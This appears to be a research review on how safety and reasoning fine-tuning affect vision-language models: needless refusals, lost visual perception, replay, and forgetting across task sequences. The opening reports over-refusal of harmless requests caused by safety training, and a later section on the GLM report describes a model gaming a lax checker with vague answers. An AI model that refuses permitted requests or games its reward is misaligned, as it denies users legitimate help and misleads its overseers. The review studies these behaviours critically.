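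Wen and colleagues' helpfulness comparisons penalise needless refusals, and SIUO has a separate score for effective answers, which marks down overly simple refusals. Qwen's effectiveness score rose from 92.2% to 95.2%. But SIUO's questions all carry a hidden danger, and Wen and colleagues don't report how often the models refused harmless requests that look risky.

The measured rise in needless refusals also depends on which harmless questions are used. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* reports that safety fine-tuning raised needless refusals more on MOSSBench, an outside test, than on the study's own harmless examples. According to *DUAL-Bench*, aggressive safety training can make a model refuse harmless pictures because their background noise resembles that of the training images. Ability tests with clean pictures would not detect these refusals.

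### Why the results differ

Only Pragma-VL used a learned reward, so the reward is an obvious candidate explanation. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) came close to isolating the effect of the reward in text-only models. They trained models on STAR-1 prompts, either by imitating the dataset's answers or by reinforcement learning against a general-purpose reward model. They also tried imitation on other datasets, including R2D-R1. AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses risky requests.

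| Model | Training | AIR-Bench | GPQA | MATH500 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | None added | 26% | 49.2 | 92.0 | 46.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Imitation, STAR-1 | 59% | 47.5 | 91.8 | 46.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reinforcement learning | 66% | 49.7 | 92.3 | 49.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Imitation, R2D-R1 | 41% | 46.5 | 86.8 | 39.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | None added | 40% | 59.5 | 96.4 | 74.2 |
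| Qwen3-8B | Imitation, STAR-1 | 51% | 59.8 | 95.5 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Reinforcement learning | 58% | 58.3 | 96.4 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Imitation, R2D-R1 | 43% | 51.8 | 91.7 | 60.1 |

Reinforcement learning did slightly better than imitation on most tests, but the choice of imitation data mattered more. On the same prompts, the two methods never differed by more than 2.7 points in reasoning, while the two imitation datasets differed by up to 14.6 points.

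These results also count against the definition in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which treats a loss of general performance as inevitable. However, training with a reward does not always prevent such a loss. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) reports heavy safety taxes and frequent needless refusals with both imitation and reinforcement learning.

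Training settings may account for much of the remaining difference. s1.1-7B lost 17 points after training on STAR-1 in Xie and colleagues' experiment. Jia and colleagues, who found almost no loss with the same data, used a learning rate one-tenth as high and allowed up to 32,000 tokens per answer instead of 5,000. DeepSeek-R1 also generated the STAR-1 data, which makes the data well suited to a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

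A model trained by reinforcement learning learns from its own outputs, which may be why it forgets less. *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) shows that if every response must pass a safety filter, the target distribution closest to the model's own in KL divergence is the model's own distribution with the rejected responses removed. If 80% of the model's responses already pass, the divergence is −log 0.8, or about 0.22. Lee, Park and colleagues had models write their own safety examples, filtered them and used ordinary fine-tuning. Reasoning stayed competitive, so developers may be able to reduce forgetting without using a reward.

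The range of training tasks differed too. Wen and colleagues mixed in general questions, while the other two studies trained only on safety examples. The SAVeR² method mixes in reasoning tasks and also compares two gradients at each step, g for safety and h for reasoning. If they conflict, meaning that g·h is negative, it replaces g with

g − (g·h / ‖h‖²) h

With g = (3, −2) and h = (0, 1), the result is (3, 0), which keeps the part of the safety update that doesn't work against reasoning. For a small enough step, the correction prevents the safety update from worsening performance on the reasoning examples in the batch, but it doesn't protect abilities that those examples don't cover.

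Finally, the studies tested different skills. AIME24 and MATH500 require long chains of reasoning, which training on DirectRefusal's one-sentence thoughts discourages, while most of Pragma-VL's six tests need only a short answer about a picture. DPO reduced performance most on MathVista, which requires more reasoning than most of the six.

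## Reasoning training that weakened visual perception

Some safety training makes a model worse at long reasoning. Training for long reasoning can in turn make a vision-language model worse at tasks where it mainly has to look. Phan and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B with versions that other developers had tuned for reasoning. They used six tests that need little reasoning:

- A-OKVQA, questions about photographs that require some general knowledge;
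- AesBench, judgements of how attractive an image is;
- V*, finding small details in large images;
- VisOnlyQA, reading shapes and positions from figures;
- OCRBench, reading text;
- R-Bench, questions about distorted images.

The tuned versions generally scored lower than the models they came from, and did so consistently on VisOnlyQA at both sizes. Their developers used different data and methods, so we can't tell from this comparison which part of the training lowered the scores.

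Phan and colleagues therefore trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B themselves, using GRPO without a KL penalty for 500 steps on ThinkLite-VL-70k, a set of mathematical problems and questions about charts and photographs. The model earned reward for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. After about 100 steps of 16 questions each, or about 1,600 questions, its score on a perception task was below that of the starting model, and by the end of training it was about 7 points below.

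The score on LISA also fell, from 65.13 before training to 57.58 after it. LISA tests whether a model can locate the part of an image that a description refers to.

This loss of visual perception is forgetting, which can happen even when the reward is correct. The reward came from checking answers against known solutions, so the loss can't come from a reward model that scored images incorrectly or gave confident wording higher scores.

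The loss was also narrower than a general decline in perception. After training on reasoning alone, scores rose on seven of the nine benchmarks in the main experiment, including VizWiz, where the score went from 50.82 to 62.45. Apart from LISA, the only score that fell was on OCRBench v2, a test of reading text, and it dropped by less than a point.

### Replay with changing weights

The proposed remedy, RECAP, mixes tasks that use older skills back into training, much as InstructGPT's developers mixed in pretraining text. In the main experiment, the model also trained on RefCOCO, where it draws a box around a described object and is rewarded for overlap with the correct box. It also learned by imitation from a set of text-reading examples.

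Mixing raises the question of how much each objective should count. Phan and colleagues found that some rewards levelled off up to three times faster than others. The format reward, for example, stopped improving after about 50 steps, while the accuracy reward kept fluctuating. RECAP therefore recalculates the weights during training from each objective's recent losses:

- μ is the average loss over the last W steps, and μ′ the average over the W steps before those;
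- c = μ′/μ measures how fast the objective is improving;
- i = σ/(μ + μ′) measures how unstable it is, where σ is the standard deviation of its recent losses;
- s = c + i is its priority.

With K objectives and a temperature T, the weight of objective k is

λₖ = K · e^(sₖ/T) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ/T)

The factor K makes the weights average 1. A high temperature keeps the weights close together, and a low one concentrates training on the objective with the highest priority. The researchers set W to 10 and T to 5.

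Here is one step with three objectives and invented losses, taking the loss on a reward to be 1 minus the reward.

| Objective | μ′ | μ | σ | c | i | Priority | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Boxes around objects | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.072 | 1.25 | 0.10 | 1.35 | 1.01 |
| Correct answers | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.330 | 1.20 | 0.30 | 1.50 | 1.04 |

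The order is what the researchers intended, with format last and correct answers first. But the weights barely differ from 1. For one objective to count twice as much as another at this temperature, their priorities would have to differ by about 3.5. That can happen early on, when a loss drops to a fraction of its earlier value. After 100 steps, though, c was close to 1 for many objectives and i was at most about 0.3, so the largest weight would exceed the smallest by about 6%. (An appendix uses half the sum of c and i, which would bring the weights closer still.)

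The paper also gives the formula for c in two ways. The main text has μ/μ′, while the algorithm and code in the appendix have μ′/μ, which fits the explanation that c rises above 1 when the loss is dropping. The difference matters most for an ability that the model is losing. If the loss for boxes rises from 0.32 to 0.40, c is 0.8 in the code's version and the weight drops to 0.95, the lowest of the three. In the main text's version, c would be 1.25 and the weight would go up. A method for preventing forgetting ought to raise the weight in this case, so it is odd that the code lowers it.

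### What replay recovered

All the trained models in the table started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Uniform replay uses the same data mixture as RECAP but gives every objective a weight of 1.

| Benchmark | Before | Reasoning only | Uniform replay | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA (locating objects) | 65.13 | 57.58 | 65.18 | 67.24 |
| OCRBench v2 (reading text) | 39.49 | 38.55 | 38.06 | 39.72 |
| VizWiz (blind people's photographs) | 50.82 | 62.45 | 54.05 | 61.97 |
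| MMBench (general visual abilities) | 71.82 | 77.84 | 75.34 | 78.52 |
| AI2D (science diagrams) | 67.62 | 74.97 | 76.43 | 78.21 |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 25.55 | 33.87 | 31.91 | 34.15 |
| MathVista (mathematics) | 61.70 | 65.50 | 65.60 | 66.70 |
| MathVerse (mathematics) | 26.29 | 40.74 | 36.07 | 40.83 |
| MathVision (mathematics) | 9.54 | 24.87 | 22.13 | 25.11 |

Uniform replay restored the LISA score but lost some of the gain in reasoning. RECAP kept both the LISA score and the reasoning gain. It scored higher than uniform replay on all nine benchmarks and higher than reasoning-only training on eight.

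The LISA score recovered partly because RefCOCO trains almost the same skill. Uniform replay also included text-reading examples, yet the OCRBench v2 score ended slightly lower than after reasoning-only training, and a variant with a smaller replay set lowered it to 35.49. To save memory, the researchers had shrunk the text images to at most 512 pixels on the longer side, which may have made them poor practice for reading small print. Adding a KL penalty to uniform replay kept the text score at its starting level but lowered every reasoning score.

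The size of RECAP's advantage over uniform replay is hard to explain. Changing the weights by a few per cent seems unlikely to add eight points on VizWiz, and the paper reports no repeated runs. In a smaller experiment on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, accuracy on ChartQA (questions about charts) fell from 70.4 to 66.1 when the researchers changed the balance between c and i from equal shares to one quarter and three quarters. That change should hardly affect the weights at T = 5, so either the method is very sensitive to small changes or scores vary by several points between runs. In the same experiment, RECAP beat uniform replay by 10.6 points on SAT, a test of spatial questions, and by 0.7 to 6.7 points on the other five benchmarks.

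### A model that stayed close to its starting point

Phan and colleagues also report an exception, MiMo-VL-7B-RL, whose scores on the same six tests of general ability stayed close to what they were before reinforcement learning. They suggest that its developers avoided the loss by rewarding many abilities at once.

The *MiMo-VL Technical Report* (2025), from the electronics company Xiaomi, describes the mixture of rewards. Rules scored answers to mathematical and scientific problems, boxes drawn around objects, counts of objects, and the start and end times of events in videos. Two learned reward models, one for text and one for images, scored open-ended answers. The report calls this part learning from human feedback, although another vision-language model ranked the answers used to train the reward models. The developers scaled every reward to between 0 and 1 and used neither a format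 reward nor a KL penalty.

The report lists 39 scores outside its reasoning tests. Reinforcement learning raised 27, lowered 10 and left two unchanged. V* went from 80.6 to 81.7 and OCRBench from 87.6 to 86.6, while RefCOCO, which tests a skill that was trained, rose from 85.7 to 89.6. Nine of the ten drops were 1.2 points or less, but the score on Video-MMMU, which tests learning from instructional videos, fell from 53.1 to 43.3. The report praises the earlier model's 53.1 and doesn't discuss the drop. It occurred even though training rewarded video skills and the score for timing events in videos rose from 38.5 to 50.0.

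The mixed training also had a drawback that before-and-after scores don't show. Xiaomi's developers found it hard to match the results of reinforcement learning on each task alone. They suspect the tasks conflicted over answer length, because reasoning problems rewarded increasingly long answers while counting and locating objects rewarded shorter ones. *Skill-Decoupled On-Policy Expert Distillation for Unified Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives more direct evidence of conflict in another mixed run. At each checkpoint, the researchers estimated the weight changes that would most improve each ability. For some pairs of abilities, these changes repeatedly had negative cosine similarity, meaning that they pointed in conflicting directions.

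MiMo-VL's starting model could also explain why it kept its abilities, in addition to the mixture of rewards. That model already wrote long chains of thought, because the developers had put large amounts of long reasoning into the last training stage before reinforcement learning. During that stage, the average answer on MMMU grew from 680 to about 2,500 tokens. Qwen2.5-VL had to learn to write long chains of thought during the training under test. If learning to do this causes the damage, MiMo-VL's would have happened before its baseline was measured.

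### One weak reward among many

When training mixes several rewards, a flaw in one can harm performance on tasks covered by the others. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a report by Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes a run with a carefully built checker for science and mathematics but poor checkers for miscellaneous questions about single and multiple images. The model learned shortcuts that repeatedly fooled the checker for multi-image questions. After step 150, the science reward stopped growing and scores on MMMU, MathVista and AI2D dropped sharply, even though the science reward was sound.

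In pilot runs, a lax checker gave high reward to a model that answered a counting question with "a correct number between 0 and 10". A model that learns to give vague answers in one subject may well give them in others. The report attributes the collapse to the weak checkers. This is plausible, but two of them were faulty at once, and the report doesn't include a repeat of the run with only those two repaired.

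Other results in the report conflict with the forgetting that Phan and colleagues saw. The developers trained copies of GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking on one domain at a time. Training on science and mathematics alone improved the average scores for locating objects, operating graphical interfaces and answering general questions about images, whereas nearly the same experiment lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's LISA score. A KL penalty doesn't explain the difference, because the developers left it out after finding that it held the model back.

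Like MiMo-VL, the GLM model had learned long reasoning from examples before reinforcement learning began. Two such models are too few to establish a pattern, but a test would be simple. Researchers could train one copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on examples of long reasoning, then run the same reinforcement learning on that copy and on the original. They would also need to measure the trained copy's perception before reinforcement learning, because the loss might occur while it learns from the examples.

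### Looking less while thinking more

One explanation for the loss is that a model attends less to the image the longer it reasons. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) interrupted three reasoning models at various stages and made them answer immediately. Accuracy rose as the models reasoned for longer, then levelled off or fell. On MMStar and HallusionBench, which depend heavily on the image, it fell more than 2 points from its peak, erasing most of the gain from reasoning.

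GPT-5 classified the wrong answers of one of these models, Vision-R1, and attributed 55% to misreading the image and 33% to faulty logic. Many of the misreadings disappeared when the model stopped reasoning earlier. But the researchers counted an error as recoverable if any of several early answers was right, so lucky guesses inflate the count. They acknowledge that this measure is loose.

They then tracked how much of Vision-R1's attention went to the image. Attention weights determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one, and they always sum to 1. In a randomly chosen example, the image's share fell almost to zero as the answer grew. Some decline is unavoidable, because the same total is spread over more tokens. The researchers got better evidence by inserting the image again at four points in the reasoning, which raised average accuracy to about 1.5 points above that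 of ordinary reasoning. Inserting a sentence such as "I have to look back" helped less.

These experiments vary how long a finished model reasons, so they don't show that reinforcement learning weakened its perception. Another measurement in the paper suggests that the problem exists before reasoning training. The researchers gave models simple claims about an image at different points in their reasoning and asked whether each was true. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had not yet had any reasoning training, fell to near 50% accuracy at the later points, the level expected from guessing. Training may therefore do harm mainly by making the model reason for longer.

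Attention to the image can rise during training. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) reports that the reasoning tokens of models trained by reinforcement learning attended more to the image than those of models without it, mainly in the later layers and across several training recipes. This is evidence against the idea that training teaches models to ignore images. It is still consistent with the decline within an answer, since attention can start higher and then fall.

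Rewarding attention directly also works poorly. Tian and colleagues rewarded a model for attending to the image, and it averaged 51.8 on six benchmarks, compared with 51.6 for ordinary GRPO. Their own method, VAPO, reached 56.0. It inserts 20 claims about the picture at random points in the reasoning, half of them false, and rewards the model for judging them correctly. A claim at the end counts about 4.5 times as much as one at the start. The model gets this reward only if its final answer is also right, so it can't gain by cutting its reasoning to almost nothing. Adding the claims to the training data as ordinary questions helped little, so the improvement seems to come from testing perception during reasoning.

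Models can also learn when to reason at length. In *Learning to Think Fast and Slow for Visual Language Models* (2025), a model with short and long thinking modes beat all its competitors on a hallucination test. The competitors differed in other ways too, so the result only modestly supports the explanation based on length.

### Answers that the test cannot read

A model can score lower without losing any ability if it changes how it writes its answers. In Phan and colleagues' evaluation, Vision-R1-7B scored 0.00 on AI2D, a multiple-choice test on which guessing would score much higher. The most likely explanation is that the scoring program could not find the model's answers.

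The same problem can exaggerate the gains from training. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 6.2% on ScienceQA, which is also multiple choice, and 64.9% after training with uniform replay. Much of that gain must have come from learning how to present the answer. The 7B model's starting score of 9.54 on MathVision also looks too low, since Tian and colleagues measured 23.2 for the same model.

For the answer format alone to explain the LISA result, the scoring program would have to fail to read about 12% of the trained model's answers. If those answers scored zero and the rest were as good as before, the score would fall from 65.13 to about 57.3. Phan and colleagues don't report how many answers the program failed to read. Such failures are possible because the reasoning-only model was trained to write solutions in words or numbers, while LISA requires the coordinates of a box.

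Differences in scoring may also explain a disagreement over V*, one of the six tests in the first comparison. Tian and colleagues found that three reasoning models scored 73.5 to 74.8 on V*, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 71.4. All three also beat Qwen2.5-VL-7B on RealWorldQA, another test with everyday images, so reasoning training evidently doesn't lower every measure of perception.

### Separating the explanations

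The third explanation is weight drift, meaning that reasoning training changed weights that the model also needs for perception. RECAP's success doesn't distinguish between the three explanations, because replay taught the model to write boxes in a readable form, gave the weights regular corrections from perception tasks, and shortened the reasoning on the mathematical questions from about 67 words to 27.

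The easiest check is to count the answers the scoring program could not read and rescore them by hand. If the loss disappears, the answer format caused it. Otherwise, researchers could compare the models from before and after training, both when they answer immediately and when they reason first. The scores below are invented and exclude unreadable answers.

| Model | Answering immediately | After reasoning |
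|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65 | 61 |
| After training, if longer reasoning is the cause | 65 | 58 |
| After training, if weight drift is the cause | 58 | 54 |

Making the trained model answer immediately restores its score if the length of reasoning alone caused the drop, but not if changes to the weights did. GLM-4.5V, a larger model from the same report as GLM-4.1V-Thinking, can answer with or without reasoning, which allows such a comparison. It scored 91.5 on RefCOCO without reasoning and 91.3 with it, and 87.2 and 86.5 on OCRBench. Its HallusionBench score rose from 59.1 to 65.4 with reasoning. Reasoning does almost no harm to perception in this model, but its developers had trained it on perception tasks and in both modes.

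A low score for immediate answers could still mean that the model had stopped using an ability rather than lost it. Briefly retraining it on a few dozen boxes would help distinguish the two. If its score on new pictures recovered almost at once, the ability was probably still there. Researchers could also repeat the reasoning training with a strict limit on answer length. If perception still got worse, that would show that long reasoning isn't necessary for the loss.

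## Forgetting across a sequence of visual tasks

Qwen2.5-VL became worse at locating objects after a single round of further training. Developers often train a model several times, for example on medical images, then geometry, then financial charts, and each round can damage what the model learned earlier. Replaying old examples limits the damage, but developers may no longer have the old data. Several research groups have argued that reinforcement learning does less damage because it changes a model less than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does.

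### Learning from the model's own answers

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained the text-only model Qwen2.5-3B in separate experiments on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. In a fourth experiment, they taught a robot-control model to pick up a can in a simulator. They trained each model with either SFT or GRPO. For GRPO, they used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. Because a single choice of settings might favour one method, they trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach.

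Scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed as GRPO improved the new skill, but they fell substantially with SFT. The contrast was greatest in mathematics, where even small gains from SFT came with sharp drops in those scores.

The proposed explanation is that a task usually has many correct answers, and reinforcement learning settles on ones the model already favours. The researchers illustrated this with a small network that sees a handwritten digit and must name any digit of the same parity, so for a 4 it may answer 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. Suppose the untrained network gives 4 a probability of 50%, 8 10%, 0 1% and the wrong answer 9 the remaining 39%. Reinforcement learning can succeed just by removing the 9, which leaves 4 at 82% and 8 at 16%. The KL divergence of the new probabilities from the old ones is then −log 0.61, or 0.49. If the SFT labels use 0 for every even digit, the network has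 to move all its probability to an answer it hardly ever gave, and the divergence is 4.6.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this kind of reinforcement learning ends at the fully correct model closest to the starting one, under simplifying assumptions that real networks may not satisfy. In the digit task, they also calculated which correct labels would change the network least. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so SFT is not inherently destructive.

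Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with text-only models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on one task and measured the average drop in performance across the other tasks, mathematics and two safety tests. The answers for SFT came from a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. Each pair in the table gives the gain on the new task and the average drop elsewhere, in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement.

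| Model | New task | SFT: gain, drop | GRPO: gain, drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Following instructions | 25.2, 27.8 | 18.4, 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | General knowledge | 11.1, 38.5 | 14.6, −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5, 36.4 | 60.4, −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Following instructions | 24.2, 5.6 | 17.0, 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General knowledge | 9.4, 14.6 | 8.4, 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Arithmetic puzzles | 10.4, 29.2 | 29.2, −0.3 |

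GRPO's KL penalty does not explain the difference. Chen and colleagues removed it and got much the same trade-off, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. The timing of the answers mattered more. A model still forgot a great deal when it imitated correct answers it had written before training began, but it forgot little or nothing when it wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data. Developers may therefore get most of the benefit without full reinforcement learning.

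Some of the loss under SFT may come from a change in how the model responds. After SFT on arithmetic puzzles, Llama-3.1-8B's win rate against GPT-4 in ordinary conversation dropped from 41.6% to 0.0%. It seems more likely that the model had started answering everything like a puzzle than that it had lost every conversational ability.

The main optimistic result for vision-language models comes from Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*. They trained Qwen2.5-VL on a series of tasks and found that the model forgot less with reinforcement learning than with SFT. They credit the way the algorithm scores answers, an explanation disputed in both text-only studies. They also point out that a model that keeps its old behaviour keeps its biases and unsafe abilities.

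### How well KL divergence predicts forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues propose using the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained one as a warning sign of forgetting. It is measured on prompts from the new task, so it doesn't require testing every old ability. In the digit experiment, a quadratic curve in this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whether the network had learned by SFT or by reinforcement learning. In the language models, it explained 71%. The total change in the network's weights explained only 34% in the digit experiment.

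Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between the same divergence and the average drop, which means divergence explains 27% of the variation, far less than 71%. But they pooled tasks on which the divergence has very different scales. A small Llama model trained with GRPO on arithmetic puzzles had a divergence of 70.6 and lost nothing, while a small Qwen model trained by SFT on general knowledge had a divergence of 3.0 and lost 14 points. Pooling them would weaken the correlation even if divergence predicted the drop well within each task.

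Within a single model and task, the divergence separates reinforcement learning from SFT well, but it is a poor guide to which of two SFT runs did more harm. Chen and colleagues list divergences for two models on three tasks, and GRPO had both the smallest divergence and the smallest drop in all six cases. They also list two kinds of SFT for each case, one trained on the larger model's answers and one on the model's own earlier answers. The SFT run with the larger divergence had the larger drop in only two of the six comparisons.

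A further test, again on text-only models, gave contradictory results. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, used only supervised methods to teach models new facts from documents. The correlation between divergence and forgetting was positive in all four comparisons on invented news stories (0.22 to 0.54), but negative in three of four on biomedical articles (−0.40 to −0.55). These results neither confirm nor refute the rule, because each correlation comes from only six trained models and would have to exceed about 0.81 in either direction to meet the usual standard of statistical significance.

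Padmanabhan and colleagues found a stronger pattern in the skills that models lost. Qwen2.5-7B scored 27.4 on a hard mathematics test after pretraining, 49.9 after its developers had trained it further as an assistant, and 24.5 after fine-tuning on the news stories. Across seven tests, a model's gain in the assistant stage correlated with its later loss, at 0.83 to 0.98 in three models and 0.56 in a fourth. If recently acquired skills are the most fragile, a model that learns several tasks in a row is most at risk of losing the latest ones.

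### Five visual tasks in a row

Luo, Wang and colleagues challenged the optimistic view in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (July 2026). They argue that earlier experiments used tasks that were too familiar. The datasets in Lai and colleagues' experiment came out two to seven years before Qwen2.5-VL, so the model may have seen similar material in pretraining.

For their own test, they chose five datasets released between May and October 2025. They preferred tasks on which the untrained model scored low and gave the correct answers low probability. They then trained Qwen3-VL models of 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters on the tasks in this order:

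1. multiple-choice questions about medical images;
2. finding the shortest route through a maze, where only a completely correct route counts;
3. geometry and other mathematics with figures;
4. putting the shuffled parts of a picture back in order;
5. questions about financial charts.

The reward was mostly the same as the test score, with partial credit for mazes and a penalty for answers under 20 words. Therefore, a faulty reward model could not have caused the losses.

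Each pair in the table gives the average accuracy on a task just after training on it, then the average accuracy on all five tasks at the end. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that limits updates according to the probability of a whole answer instead of each token. CPO (Continual Policy Optimization), the researchers' remedy, is GSPO with added protection for certain weights. Only the second GRPO row has a KL penalty (β = 0.04).

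| Method | 2B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57.5, 35.3 | 62.8, 40.3 | 62.6, 42.6 |
| GRPO | 55.9, 44.3 | 59.3, 48.5 | 66.1, 56.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 48.8, 42.3 | 58.7, 52.2 | No run |
| GSPO | 64.7, 49.9 | 70.1, 55.9 | 69.4, 55.6 |
| CPO | 65.3, 53.8 | 69.7, 67.3 | 69.2, 67.5 |

Reinforcement learning does cause forgetting. GRPO lost about 10 to 12 points and GSPO about 14 or 15. SFT lost 20 to 22 points, so these averages still fit the weaker claim that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT.

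The results after each stage are less favourable to it. The mazes came second, and the mathematics training that followed did great damage to them:

| Model | Method | Mazes, just learned | Mazes, after mathematics | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | SFT | 63.8 | 45.8 | 18.0 |
| 2B | GRPO | 54.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| 2B | GSPO | 68.0 | 47.8 | 20.2 |
| 4B | SFT | 72.8 | 52.8 | 20.0 |
| 4B | GRPO | 46.1 | 11.0 | 35.1 |
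| 4B | GSPO | 85.9 | 59.6 | 26.3 |
| 8B | SFT | 70.0 | 59.0 | 11.0 |
| 8B | GRPO | 73.5 | 50.9 | 22.6 |
| 8B | GSPO | 79.2 | 43.2 | 36.0 |

At every size, both kinds of reinforcement learning lost more accuracy than SFT in this step. SFT's drop became larger than theirs later, when training on picture puzzles and charts reduced its maze accuracy to about 5% or less. Luo and colleagues do not discuss reinforcement learning's larger drop in this step, but it is the clearest counterexample in their data to the idea that reinforcement learning always forgets less.

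Their examples suggest that a model can also carry over the wrong habits. One mathematics question shows the graph of a function and asks for the difference between its highest and lowest values on an interval. After mathematics training, the GSPO model worked out a formula, found the turning points and correctly answered 4. After chart training, it estimated the values from the graph, misread the lowest one and answered 6. The chart task accepts estimates within a tolerance, so training on it may have taught the model to read values off a graph instead of calculating them. One example can't establish this, but briefly retraining the model on mathematics would help test it.

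### Measuring KL divergence on the wrong prompts

Luo and colleagues attribute the forgetting to GRPO computing the KL penalty only on the current task. If a weight slightly affects answers about charts but strongly affects routes through mazes, changing it during chart training barely increases the penalty but may ruin the model's routes. Phan and colleagues had raised the same objection, which also fits the finding that a stronger KL penalty did not fix InstructGPT's performance losses.

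The paper gives a bound on how much performance an old task can lose:

loss ≤ B · √(H · D / 2)

B is the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards, and H is the maximum number of tokens in an answer. D is the average KL divergence per token between the old model and the new one. To measure D, developers would need prompts from the old task and answers from the old model.

The proof has three steps. The average reward can change by at most B times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two models assign to the same set of answers. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to the square root of half the models' KL divergence over whole answers. That divergence is the sum of the divergences at each token, or H · D.

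If the reward runs from 0 to 1, answers have 200 tokens and the divergence is 0.001 per token, the bound is √(200 × 0.001 / 2), or 0.32, so accuracy could fall by up to 32 percentage points. For answers of 2,048 tokens, the limit in these experiments, the same divergence per token gives a bound of 1.01, which is uninformative because accuracy cannot fall by more than 100 points. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 5 points with 200-token answers would require a divergence of at most 0.000025 per token.

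A large divergence also doesn't imply forgetting, since it may come only from changes in wording. So although the bound shows that limiting the divergence is enough to limit forgetting, it can't show that an ordinary KL penalty must fail.

That penalty raised final accuracy from 48.5% to 52.2% at 4B but lowered it from 44.3% to 42.3% at 2B. The mazes account for most of both changes. Averaged over the other four tasks, the penalty raised final accuracy by 0.3 points at 4B and 0.7 at 2B. It also reduced the accuracy lost after each task was learned, from 10.9 to 6.5 points at 4B and from 11.6 to 6.5 at 2B, although the 2B model had learned less to begin with. Luo and colleagues conclude that the penalty limits learning without reliably helping retention. The evidence is too weak to confirm or reject that conclusion, because each setting was run only once and one task strongly affected the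 results.

They also say that Shenfeld and colleagues credit the KL penalty for some of reinforcement learning's resistance to forgetting. But *RL's Razor* used no KL penalty in its reinforcement learning runs, and argues that the model stays close to its starting point without one.

### Protecting the weights that moved most

CPO tries to limit the divergence on old tasks without using any old data. It works as follows:

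1. Train on the first task with ordinary GSPO and save the weights before and after.
2. Within each block of weights, mark the ones that moved furthest. The researchers marked 2.5% in the 4B and 8B models and 10% in the 2B model.
3. Train on the next task with an added penalty on any movement of the marked weights away from their saved values.
4. Mark the weights that moved furthest this time, keep the earlier marks and go on to the next task.

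The objective that training minimises during a new task is

reinforcement learning loss + λ · (average of |θ − θ′| over the marked weights)

where θ is a weight's current value, θ′ its value at the end of the previous task, and λ is 100. By the fifth task, the marks can cover at most 10% of the weights in the larger models and 40% in the 2B model.

For small weight changes, a standard approximation of the KL divergence on the old task is half the sum of F · (θ − θ′)² over all the weights, ignoring interactions between weights. Here θ − θ′ is the change in a weight, and F is the Fisher information, which measures how strongly that weight affects the model's output probabilities. Computing F would require old prompts and extra calculation. Luo and colleagues argue that weights with a large F tend to receive large updates, so the distance a weight moved during the old task can serve as a rough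 substitute for F.

This link is weaker in practice than in the proof. The proof assumes plain gradient descent, in which weights with larger gradients take larger steps. The experiments used AdamW, which divides each weight's update by the typical size of its recent gradients and so removes much of that difference. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that weight changes predicted forgetting only moderately well even after weighting them by Fisher information, with an R² of 0.58. The better argument for CPO comes from an experiment in which the researchers replaced one part of the method at a time, using the 4B model:

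| Method | Just after training | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 |
| Penalty on randomly marked weights | 69.2 | 56.2 |
| Squared penalty on the weights that moved most | 69.7 | 57.4 |
| CPO | 69.7 | 67.3 |

Marking the same number of weights at random achieved almost nothing, so the choice of weights matters. The form of the penalty matters just as much. A squared penalty strongly resists large movements but hardly resists small ones, and many of the marked weights drifted slightly. An absolute-value penalty resists small movements as strongly as large ones, so most of the marked weights stayed where they were. The researchers report only one strength for the squared penalty, and a stronger one might have worked better.

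More than half of CPO's 11.4-point advantage over GSPO comes from the mazes, where final accuracy was 73.7% with CPO and 43.2% with GSPO. CPO helped the 2B model much less. With CPO, that model still lost 11.5 points on average between learning a task and finishing the sequence, and its final accuracy on mazes was only 23.7%.

### Abilities outside the sequence

Luo and colleagues also tested the models on other benchmarks, which give eleven scores in all. The table shows the average for the 4B model and five of the individual scores.

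| Benchmark | Before training | SFT | GRPO | GSPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eleven scores | 59.5 | 44.9 | 53.1 | 50.9 | 64.3 |
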